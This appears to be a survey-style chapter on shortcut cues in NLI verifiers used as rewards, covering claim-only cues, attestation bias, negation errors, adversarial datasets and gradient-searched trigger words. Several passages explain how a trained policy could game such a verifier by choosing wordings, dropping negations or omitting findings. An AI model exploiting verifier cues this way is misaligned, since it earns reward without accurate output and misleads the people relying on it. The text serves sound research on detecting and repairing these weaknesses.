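The machine-written hypotheses were more formulaic than the human ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a longer version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) limited Naive Bayes to the ten most informative words. Its accuracy still exceeded 60% on all three machine-written sets but barely beat the majority rate on SNLI. Some cues, such as "There" for entailment and "Someone" for neutral, came directly from the example in the prompt.

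GPT-4's labels were about as accurate as SNLI's. The researchers agreed with 94% of them in a sample of 300, against 93% for SNLI. GPT-4's hypotheses also contained cues found in the crowd workers' hypotheses. A BERT classifier trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on new ones from the crowd workers.

These three models date from 2023, and the researchers did not filter their output, though many developers would. Later models may write more varied hypotheses. But training a verifier on unfiltered machine-written pairs risks exposing it to stronger claim-only cues than those in SNLI.

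### Could ignore the premise, or do?

A claim-only classifier can show that a dataset contains cues, but not that a verifier uses them, because the verifier has both texts and may have learned to compare them. To test whether ordinary NLI models use the cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their claim-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts, but a model that used only the classifier's cues would have got nearly all of the hard pairs wrong.

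Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make this objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They compare the situation to teaching a student with exercises that allow cheating. The student has to cheat if the teacher removes the relevant text, but a student who has the text may still learn to do the exercise properly.

To find out which had happened, they took 300 SNLI pairs that a claim-only or simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking the ox in a green field, so the hypothesis is a contradiction. In the edited premise she is riding it in the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed. A model that ignored the premise would keep the old label and be wrong.

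RoBERTa, trained on SNLI in the usual way, gave the new label in about 73% of cases where a new premise changed the correct label. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, but 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. In those cases, the hypothesis contains the kind of added detail that usually marks a neutral hypothesis, although the new premise supports that detail. Each change had only 50 examples, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a verifier with this weakness would give too little reward to specific claims that the evidence fully supports.

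In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the test and applied it to more models. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from a random other pair, which made the correct label almost always neutral. They then counted how often the model's prediction changed. Predictions changed between 47% and 82% of the time for models trained on MultiNLI, and at least 97% of the time for models trained on RTE, an older and smaller dataset with weaker claim-only cues.

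The results support part of the objection. Models do not always rely on strong cues in a dataset. For one reading-comprehension dataset, a model with only half of the input did extremely well, yet models with the full input responded to changes in the other half about 98% of the time. Models do rely on the cues in MultiNLI, where RoBERTa-base changed its verdict in 73% of cases, which happens to match its accuracy on Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises. The tests differ, but in both the model usually takes account of the premise and fails to in about a quarter of cases. Srikanth and Rudinger emphasise the usual behaviour, while Elazar and colleagues emphasise the failures. The failures matter more when the verifier is used as a reward, because a policy can learn to write claims that cause them.

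As with word overlap, standard accuracy does not reveal whether a model relies on these cues. Elazar and colleagues trained the language model T5-large on MultiNLI with and without extra pairs that had random premises and the label "neutral". Both versions scored 89.3% on ordinary pairs. When given a random premise, the version trained without the extra pairs changed its verdict 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the version trained with them. Passing this test does not make a verifier sound, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, and a verifier that relied entirely on word overlap would pass easily.

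### Claims that the model already believes

A prompted language model used as a verifier may not have learned the habits of SNLI's writers, but it may still accept a claim without evidence because the claim appeared in its pre-training data. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) call this attestation bias in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. A model is more likely to answer that a premise entails a hypothesis if it would label the hypothesis true without the premise.

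Their main experiment uses random premises. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The researchers keep the hypothesis and the names but replace the rest of the premise, which might become "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is still true, but it no longer follows from the premise. They also ask the same model whether the hypothesis is true, false or unknown. If the model's entailment predictions depended only on the relation between the two sentences, it should wrongly predict entailment equally often whatever its answer to this question.

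With random premises, LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to report a false entailment when it classified the hypothesis as true, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely, and PaLM-540B was 2.0 times as likely. The researchers found that about 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by accident. These could explain part of the difference only if they were more common among the hypotheses that the models classified as true.

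Names seem to trigger a model's memory of a claim. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in valid entailments with other common names of the same type, such as one place for another, the share that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92% to 55%. The inference from "India exports tons of rice" to "India exports rice" doesn't depend on the country, so the change wouldn't have affected a model that relied on the premise. Instructing the models to ignore their prior knowledge made little difference.

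Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, found an even stronger effect in GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-70B, which they prompted without worked examples. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, both models scored above 80 when the correct label agreed with the model's belief about the hypothesis, but about 0 when it didn't. The test uses deliberately difficult pairs, in which the entailment holds in one direction only ("bought" implies "owns", but "owns" does not imply "bought"). Memory probably has less influence when the evidence plainly settles a claim.

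McKenna and colleagues also found that models predict entailment more often when the hypothesis uses a more common verb phrase than the premise. This is a reasonable guess, since specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they imply, as "sprint" is rarer than "run". *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports the same tendency in newer experiments. Models trained on NLI data do poorly on pairs where word frequency suggests the wrong label, so training taught them this cue too.

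### Tests from 2026

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, let a language model check a claim and name the sentences it relied on. They delete those sentences and ask again, for several rounds. A verifier that depends on the evidence should soon answer "not enough info". One of their measures is

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

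where a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and a₁ the share of claims that still get the original correct label after the first one. If a₀ is 0.80 and a₁ is 0.60, the sensitivity is only 0.25.

The models Deng and colleagues tested often kept their verdicts after evidence was removed. When the sentence about Queen's origins was gone, for instance, one model cited an unrelated sentence for the same conclusion. For Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER, the share of unchanged verdicts levelled off well above zero. Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on what they learned in pre-training than on the evidence. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be legitimate, since a document can support a claim in several places and the model may at first cite only one of them.

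A prompt can explicitly call for this behaviour. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses one that has the model judge a claim by the provided information "and your internal knowledge". A reward based on such a prompt would, by design, give credit for claims the model remembers.

One recent result points towards false rejection instead. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tested two local models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, as judges of which new claims another model should learn. Neither accepted any true new facts that came without a source, and both rarely accepted a lie. With a source, phi4 accepted 99% of the true new facts and Llama 3.2 only 65%. This is consistent with attestation bias, because the judges could not have memorised new facts. If Llama 3.2's judgements were used as a reward, its errors would penalise well-supported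 but unfamiliar claims. Both judges are small by current standards, as is Llama-3.1-8B, so these experiments do not settle how strong the bias is in the largest models.

### The same bonus for any evidence

A claim-only cue raises the score whatever the evidence is, whereas a policy can exploit word overlap only by fitting its words to the evidence. Suppose a verifier adds two numbers, one for how well the evidence supports the claim and one for the claim's wording, and uses the logistic function to convert the sum into a probability of entailment. Suppose also that a certain wording adds 0.5 to the sum. The table shows how this wording affects three claims, using the logarithmic reward of Roit and colleagues and a support rate with a threshold of 0.5.

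| What the evidence does | Probability without the cue | Probability with the cue | Gain in log reward | Counts as supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives little support | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.43 | No, with or without the cue |
| Leaves the claim borderline | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.25 | Only with the cue |
| Supports the claim | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.05 | Yes, with or without the cue |

Under the logarithmic reward, the cue raises the reward most for the claim with the least support. Under a threshold, it matters only for borderline claims, which it moves from no credit to full credit. Real verifiers do not separate the effect of the cue from that of the evidence so neatly, and the failures in the random-premise tests may be concentrated in certain types of claim.

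A verifier with SNLI's cues would give higher scores to short, general claims and lower scores to claims with reasons, superlatives or added details, even when the evidence contains them. A policy could learn this style once and gain reward on every prompt. This is an inference from how classifiers and prompted models judge fixed sentences, since none of these experiments trained a policy against the verifier.

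A verifier with attestation bias favours claims that it already treats as true. This may not matter to a designer who only wants true statements, as long as what the verifier learned is correct, but it can be out of date. Schuster and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep failed to ever win Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. A verifier trained on older text might accept this claim even when the evidence reports her victory, and a policy trained on the same text would probably write it.

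## Negation words as a cue

Negation words are among the claim-only cues in NLI and fact-verification data. A verifier may treat any "not" or "no" as a sign of contradiction, or it may make the opposite mistake and overlook a "not" that reverses the meaning.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) give an example of the first failure from MultiNLI in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. The premise is that enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of *The Lion King* dwindles, and the hypothesis is that the production "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The premise entails the hypothesis, but the model they examined predicted contradiction. Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) give an example of the second failure in *Not another Negation Benchmark*. For the premise "Not even then did he lose patience" and the hypothesis "Only then did he lose patience", their model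 predicted entailment.

In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) added "not" to the premise, the hypothesis or both in pairs from existing datasets. One of their MultiNLI pairs, about a vacant lot, distinguishes the two failures. The last two columns show the verdicts of two imaginary verifiers, each with a pure form of one failure.

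| Premise: the lot... | Hypothesis: the lot... | Correct label | Any "not" means contradiction | Every "not" is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had been vacant | had been vacant | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| had not been vacant | had been vacant | Contradiction | Contradiction | Entailment |
| had been vacant | had not been vacant | Contradiction | Contradiction | Entailment |
| had not been vacant | had not been vacant | Entailment | Contradiction | Entailment |

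### What the training data teach about "not"

In the MultiNLI development set, 61% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions and only 21% are entailments, according to Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. To see whether a trained model uses this cue, they reworded hypotheses so that each contained a negation but kept its meaning. They had 180 of these, half of them entailments and half neutral. They then looked at how RoBERTa-large divided its probability between contradiction and entailment:

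contradiction share = P(contradiction) / [ P(contradiction) + P(entailment) ]

The harmless negation raised this share by 0.195 on average. The corresponding figure for contradiction against neutral was only 0.051.

The datasets also give models little practice with negations that affect the label. Hossain and colleagues examined 100 MultiNLI pairs containing negation and found that deleting the negation left the label unchanged in 52% of them. This was true of 78% of the entailments and 83% of the neutral pairs, but only 24% of the contradictions. In SNLI, only 1.2% of sentences contain negation, compared with 9% in Wikipedia and 17% to 30% in the other English texts the researchers counted, which included books, reviews and conversations.

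### The stress tests

Naik and colleagues sampled the MultiNLI errors of the best-performing sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence in a pair into a list of numbers before comparing them. They attributed 29% of the sampled errors to word overlap and 13% to negation words, then built tests for these and other weaknesses.

Three of the tests add a tautology, a statement that is always true, to the premise or hypothesis of every pair in the MultiNLI development set. This does not change the truth value of the premise or hypothesis, so the label stays the same. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the share of its words that also occur in the premise. The length test adds "and true is true" to the premise five times. The table gives accuracy in percent for four leading models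 of the time and two simple baselines, on genres that also occur in the training data.

| Model | Unchanged pairs | Negation | Word overlap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie–Bansal encoder | 74.2 | 39.5 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| Gated-attention encoder | 73.7 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 49.5 | 53.7 | 48.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| BiLSTM baseline | 70.2 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 49.7 |
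| Word-sum baseline | 63.5 | 43.7 | 53.6 | 48.0 |

The negation test lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, but the word-overlap test, which adds no negation word, lowered it by 17. The six-point difference could come from "not", from the word "false" or from the extra length of the phrase, so the 23-point drop is not strong evidence that the models rely on "not". Naik and colleagues also found that wrong verdicts of "contradiction" were no more common than on the unchanged pairs, and that the additional errors were wrong verdicts of "neutral". They concluded that the loss of word overlap had a stronger effect than the negation.

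The rewording experiment by Jacovi and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence for the negation cue than the more widely known stress test. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Wallace and colleagues, in which adding negation words to SNLI hypotheses reduced accuracy on entailed and neutral pairs to almost zero.

Another stress test covers contradictions without "not", made by replacing a word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The six models recognised between 6% and 36% of these contradictions and labelled most of the others "entailment". Of the word pairs that both the best and the worst model recognised, 90% had appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57% of the pairs that both missed. The models had apparently learned particular word pairs. In a test with numbers, they often rejected correct hypotheses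 containing "more than" or "less than", perhaps because crowd workers had used these phrases to write false sentences.

Naik and colleagues also retrained two of the models on data that included the negation tautology. The BiLSTM baseline's accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, nearly its score on unchanged pairs. When they replaced the tautology with "green is not red", accuracy fell back to 49.0%, because the model had learned to ignore only the phrase used in training.

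### Successes that depended on an irrelevant "not"

A negation word in the premise can also work as a cue. McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, tested five neural networks on 88 pairs such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story". The second sentence repeats part of the first but does not follow from it. The networks got between 3% and 24% of the pairs right, where guessing would give 50%.

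Most of the pairs the networks got right had a negation word in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "They heard the tapes are of no importance" and "They heard the tapes". The negation is unrelated to why the inference fails. When McCoy and Linzen removed all negation words from the pairs, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%, and the best network went from about 21 correct answers to about three.

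About half of MultiNLI's few counterexamples to the lexical-overlap heuristic have the same pattern. A test that deletes the premise cannot detect this cue, and a challenge set with many irrelevant negations would make a verifier look better than it is.

### When the negation decides the label

Hossain and colleagues applied the procedure from the vacant-lot example to 500 pairs each from RTE, SNLI and MultiNLI. This produced 4,500 new pairs, which people then labelled. The table shows RoBERTa's percentage accuracy after training on the dataset the pairs came from. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which the researchers added 70% of the new pairs to the training data and tested on the rest.

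| Source of pairs | Original pairs | New pairs | Always the most common label | Held-back pairs, ordinary training | Held-back pairs, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.8 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 64.4 | 88.2 |
| SNLI | 91.6 | 51.9 | 56.5 | 52.0 | 75.3 |
| MultiNLI | 87.9 | 66.7 | 39.3 | 64.0 | 67.3 |

RoBERTa scored 88.0% on the MultiNLI development pairs that already contained a negation, so the standard test did not reveal the problem. The extra training helped a lot on RTE and SNLI but little on MultiNLI. Some of the larger gains may come from learning which label is common rather than from a better grasp of negation, since 79% of the new RTE pairs have the same label. The new MultiNLI pairs have the most evenly divided labels.

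Truong and colleagues built a harder set, NaN-NLI, from example sentences in a grammar book. In its 258 pairs, the negation usually applies to only part of the premise. "They saw not one but three dolphins", for example, means that they did see three dolphins. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI had an F1 of 0.86 on ordinary MultiNLI pairs with negation, 0.68 on the MultiNLI-based pairs of Hossain and colleagues, and 0.58 on NaN-NLI. It labelled every hypothesis correctly for only 12 of the 48 premises.

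Most of the model's errors on NaN-NLI were wrong verdicts of "entailment", whereas on the other two sets it did best on contradictions. Truong and colleagues attribute the NaN-NLI errors to word overlap, since the two sentences in each pair are nearly identical, and the stronger results on contradictions to the link between negation and contradiction in the training data. The same model can therefore show either failure, depending on how closely the hypothesis follows the wording of the premise. A policy that copies most of its words from the evidence would mainly encounter the second failure.

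### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that language models of the time scored poorly on most NLI benchmarks that focus on negation, and that larger models did almost no better. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), later training to follow instructions did help. The same paper cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the question contained a simple negation. Because that audit concerns ethical decisions, it is weak evidence of how often such models misjudge evidence.

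Rezaei and Blanco (2025) further pre-trained BERT and RoBERTa on Wikipedia sentences in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*. In one task, the model is given a sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. In the other, it is given two sentences and predicts whether the second really followed the first. The false continuations are the true ones with a negation added or removed. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", the model should accept "It didn't display any images" and reject "It displayed some images".

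On the new RTE pairs of Hossain and colleagues, the second task raised BERT-base's accuracy from 52.7% to 74.5%, still below the 78.9% that always giving the most common label would achieve. On the MultiNLI pairs, the best version of BERT-base reached only 65.1%, up from 63.5%, and RoBERTa-large stayed at 69.9%.

Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, extended the first task to 214 negation cues, including prefixes and suffixes ("uncomfortable", "careless") and phrases ("no longer"). Training on the prefixes and suffixes raised RoBERTa-large from 54.1% to 68.0% on CondaQA, a question-answering test about negated statements. The gain is much smaller when compared with two other results. In a control experiment, further pre-training on sentences without negation brought the same model to 63.9%, and Rezaei and Blanco had got 64.9% from RoBERTa-large without any further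 pre-training.

The results on entailment were weaker. NMoNLI is a test in which negation reverses the usual direction of an inference. "She is eating an apple" entails "She is eating fruit", but "She is not eating fruit" entails "She is not eating an apple". RoBERTa-large, trained on SNLI, scored 6.0%, far below chance, which suggests that it ignored the "not" and applied the affirmative rule. Further pre-training brought it to 21.5% at best, and one version fell to 4.5%. Models trained on NMoNLI's own training set exceed 99%, so models can learn the pattern when they need it to fit the training data. But the retraining by Naik and colleagues showed that success on one pattern may not carry over to another.

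The largest model Tan and Blanco tested has three billion parameters. A leading late-2026 model used as a judge may make far fewer of these errors. But many systems use small verifiers because they take little compute to run inside a training loop.

### Underpaid and overpaid claims

A verifier that associates "not" with contradiction gives true negative statements too little reward. The shift that Jacovi and colleagues measured gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the evidence supports the claim "The clinic stayed closed", and the verifier's probabilities are 0.80 for entailment, 0.10 for neutral and 0.10 for contradiction. The contradiction share is then 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. If rewording the claim as "The clinic did not open" raises that share by 0.195 and leaves the neutral probability unchanged, entailment falls to about 0.625 and contradiction rises to about 0.275. The table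 compares the two claims under three of the reward formulas described earlier, with the same illustrative weights of 1, −0.1 and −5 for the weighted sum.

| Reward | "The clinic stayed closed" | "The clinic did not open" |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of entailment probability | −0.22 | −0.47 |
| Counts as supported, threshold 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Counts as supported, threshold 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Weighted sum | 0.29 | −0.76 |

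The weighted sum heavily penalizes the harmless "not", but under GRPO even a small penalty can matter. If three of four sampled answers use the first wording and the fourth uses the negated one, with everything else equal, the negated answer receives an advantage of −1.73 under both the logarithm and the weighted sum.

A policy could avoid the penalty on negation words by rewording its claims, which would do little harm. But some negative findings, such as "The scan showed no fracture", have no convenient affirmative form. The policy could leave these out, since a support rate does not penalize omissions. A medical summary might then lack information the doctor needed, even if every sentence in it were true.

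A verifier that misses negation rewards false claims too highly. If the evidence is "The drug did not reduce deaths", the claim "The drug reduced deaths" gets the same reward as the true one. The same happens when a claim adds "not" to an affirmative finding. Because the rewards are equal, training doesn't push the policy toward the false version, but it doesn't correct a policy that already produces it. Roit and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which cannot reduce errors that the NLI model fails to detect.

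A verifier with both failures could reward a false claim more than the true one. Suppose it ignores "not" when it compares the texts but still lowers the score of any claim that contains the word. It would then score "The drug reduced deaths" above "The drug did not reduce deaths", even when the source supports the second. The policy would learn to drop negations but not to add them, because adding a "not" to an affirmative finding would lower its reward. Consistent with this pattern, a RoBERTa model that Truong and colleagues had also trained on the pairs of Hossain and colleagues predicted entailment significantly more often when the hypothesis contained no negation.

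By contrast, McCoy and Linzen's networks were more likely to reject a hypothesis when only the premise contained a negation. A verifier with this bias would often penalise a claim that drops a "not" from the evidence, though for the wrong reason. It would also penalise true claims drawn from evidence with an unrelated negation. Whether training pushes a policy to drop negations or keep them therefore depends on the verifier.

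### How to measure the effect in a policy

These effects on a policy are inferred from classifiers, and no published training run appears to have tracked how a policy's use of negation changed. Roit and colleagues write that their NLI model passes its biases on to the policy's summaries, but their evidence, a gap between human judgements and the NLI score, does not isolate the effect of negation.

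To measure this, researchers could train the same starting model twice, once against a verifier with a known negation error and once against the same verifier with that error repaired. The second run is a control, because training can change the length and style of answers for other reasons. At regular intervals, both policies would answer the same prompts, whose evidence contains a negative finding that a good answer should include.

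Human readers, or a held-out verifier that has passed tests of negation, would then sort the answers by whether they state the finding with a negation word, state it in other words, omit it or reverse it. Counting "not" alone would be misleading, since a policy might replace "not able" with "unable". If under-rewarding affects the policy, the first run should produce fewer negation words than the second, and more rewordings or omissions. If over-rewarding does, the first run's policy should reverse more findings.

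If 20% of sentences contain a negation before training and 15% after, a modest sample of about 900 sentences from each stage would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed would be somewhat higher in practice because sentences from the same answer resemble each other. Reversed findings are probably much rarer than negation words, so studying them would require more prompts.

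## What adversarial test sets show

An adversarial test set consists of examples chosen because models are likely to get them wrong. Some sets, such as HANS, FEVER Symmetric and the stress tests, target weaknesses their designers already suspected. Other sets come from people or programs that look for anything that fools a particular model. If a verifier fails on a set made from templates, the developer learns which cue is probably to blame. A failure on a freely written set can have many causes, but it may expose a weakness nobody had thought of.

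### Old templates and large language models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assembled Shortcut Suite in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* to see whether large language models still fail on template-based tests. Three of its six parts come from HANS and cover the lexical-overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics. The other three alter 3,000 MultiNLI pairs. The negation part adds a tautology such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. The position part repeats a tautology such as "red is red" five times at the start or end of one of the sentences. The style part rewrites the premise in biblical English.

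The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of five of the eight models when prompted without worked examples. The HANS columns cover only the cases where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
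| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 43.0 |

GPT-4 rejected every false claim in the lexical-overlap part of HANS and accepted 97% of the true ones. Mistral-7B's high scores on the HANS columns mean much less, because it tends to answer "neutral" and accepted only 54% of the true claims in the same part.

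GPT-4 lost 31 points with the added negation and 18 with the repeated phrases, so irrelevant text probably explains some of the loss. But unlike the older models in the stress tests, GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often when the hypothesis contained a negation. This suggests that the negation words themselves contributed to the loss. Some of the "errors" are debatable for a verifier, though. Evidence with no information about colours does not obviously support the claim that green is not red, and a strict fact-checker might call the extended claim unsupported.

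Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless the prompt asks them to reason step by step. Their results for the three sizes of Llama 2 only partly support this. With a few worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on the lexical-overlap counterexamples was 75% for the smallest model, 49% for the middle one and 4% for the largest. Without worked examples, all three scored about 40%, and the largest did best on the other two parts of HANS. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score on the constituent counterexamples from 80% to 94% but lowered its score on the subsequence ones from 74% to 61%. A developer who uses a prompted model as a verifier therefore needs to test it with the same prompt that will be used to produce the rewards. The models' stated confidence rarely fell below 60%, so it was little help in spotting these errors.

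### Two versions of the same evidence

FEVER Symmetric pairs each claim with one piece of evidence that supports it and one that refutes it. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) applied this idea on a much larger scale. Wikipedia's editors constantly update facts, so the edit histories contain many sentences in two versions that differ in one detail. Annotators read about 305,000 revised sentences and found that 35% of the revisions changed a fact. Writers then composed a claim that the old version supports and the new one refutes and, where possible, a second claim with the verdicts reversed. The resulting dataset, VitaminC, has more than 400,000 claim-evidence pairs, including some with artificial revisions.

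One edit raised the Prius family's total sales from 4.7 million cars to 5.264 million. One claim is that sales were below 5 million, and the other is that they were above that. As in FEVER Symmetric, a model cannot determine the verdict from the claim's wording alone. Counting the words that the claim and the evidence share does not help either, because neither sales figure appears in the claims. For this reason, the writers were told to avoid copying exact phrases and values.

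ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, classified 95% of ordinary FEVER claims correctly after training on FEVER. But when the evidence for a claim was replaced with a contrasting version, the model changed its verdict in only 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised that rate to 86% and lowered accuracy on FEVER by less than one percentage point. Adding MultiNLI instead raised the rate only to 62%, so VitaminC's contrasting pairs helped more than extra data of the usual kind.

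Training on VitaminC helped less on tests that were less similar to it. Accuracy rose from 81% to 92% on FEVER Symmetric, but Schuster and colleagues had used the same method to build VitaminC's artificial revisions. On claims that contestants had written to defeat FEVER models, accuracy rose from 62% to 69%. On Adversarial NLI, it rose from 33%, no better than guessing, to 39%.

### People who try to fool the model

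Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, comes from a contest between crowd workers and models. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected it in three rounds, each of which followed the same loop:

1. A worker receives a short passage and a label, and writes a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. The current model classifies the pair, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each label.
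3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the later ones.
4. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, with a third to settle disagreements.
5. After the round, the researchers train a new model on the enlarged data and start again with new passages.

In one pair from the second round, the passage explains that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. The hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The model predicted entailment, perhaps because the passage mentions both.

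The first round used a large BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The later rounds used groups of RoBERTa models, so that workers could not just exploit one model's quirks. The training sets include pairs that the model got right, but the test sets contain only confirmed model errors. The last three columns of the table give RoBERTa's test accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 33%. "All data" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI.

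| Round | Source of passages | Confirmed errors, % of pairs | Trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Trained on all data | All data, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia | 18.3 | 47.6 | 73.8 | 49.7 |
| 2 | Wikipedia | 8.1 | 25.4 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| 3 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 8.6 | 22.1 | 44.4 | 42.8 |

Workers needed an average of 6.4 attempts to fool the later models, up from 3.4. The examples they found were also harder for the final model.

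RoBERTa scored below 33% partly because the researchers kept the pairs that fooled RoBERTa models in the second and third rounds. BERT was weaker on SNLI and MultiNLI, but when trained on those two datasets it scored about 29% on both rounds, better than RoBERTa. ANLI puts models similar to the one that workers attacked at a disadvantage, so its scores don't rank models neutrally.

The last column shows that claim-only cues remained after adversarial collection. In the second and third rounds, RoBERTa did almost as well with the hypothesis alone as with the whole pair. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult the test is, but a claim-only score of 43% to 46% also means that the hypotheses predict the labels to some extent. A claim-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than guessing on ANLI, so the cues are mostly new. This makes sense, because a hypothesis with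 an old cue would usually have led the attacked model to the right answer.

Training on ANLI helped with some known weaknesses more than others. When Nie and colleagues added it to RoBERTa's training data, the clear gain was on the numbers stress test, where the model's score rose from 62% to 81%. Its negation score barely moved (61.9% to 62.2%) and its word-overlap score fell slightly (67.9% to 67.4%), although the paper describes ANLI as particularly useful for several of the stress tests, including these two. The gain on numbers fits what the workers wrote, since 38% of the first-round examples that the researchers analysed involved numbers or quantities. More than half of the examples in every round needed background knowledge.

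Recent models score higher on ANLI than RoBERTa did in 2019, but they have not solved it. RoBERTa scored 53.7% overall after training on ANLI. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) reports average scores over the three rounds of 57.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 63.6% for Mistral Large 3, 71.4% for GPT-4o and 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7 reasons before it answers and was tested on only part of the set. The newer models' training data may include ANLI pairs, because the dataset has been public for years. Some studies use only part of the test set, such as *Lost in Inference* (2024), which uses only the third and hardest round.

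The 2026 study also removed the nouns from the texts. GPT-4o kept 56% of its advantage over guessing on MultiNLI, but only 26% on ANLI. Without nouns, many pairs no longer contain enough information to determine the label. Either MultiNLI has more cues that survive the deletion, or GPT-4o memorized more MultiNLI pairs.

### Automatic search for trigger words

A program can also search for text that fools a model. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for single words that change a model's verdict when placed in front of any hypothesis. The search starts with a filler word such as "the". It then uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. From these it estimates which replacement word would most raise the probability of a chosen wrong label across a batch of examples,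 makes that replacement, and repeats.

On SNLI, one well-chosen word reduced accuracy on entailed pairs from about 90% to nearly zero. The words also worked on a model that the search had not used. Many were negations or words about sleep, which word counts in SNLI's hypotheses had already linked to contradiction. The search thus found known claim-only cues without being given a list of candidates. A negation can change what a hypothesis means, so some of the changed verdicts may be defensible, but words with no such effect reduced accuracy almost as much.

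It was much harder to make a model accept a false hypothesis. The best trigger words lowered accuracy on contradictions by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because the models rely on word overlap to recognise entailment, and no fixed word can increase the overlap with every premise. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) repeated the SNLI test and found a similar asymmetry. Its search for a word that would turn contradictions into entailments found one that reduced accuracy from 80% to 66%, but a random word reduced it to 67%. Random words also worked well in the other direction, and one brought accuracy on entailed pairs below 1%. The model seems to treat almost any out-of-place word as a reason to reject a claim.

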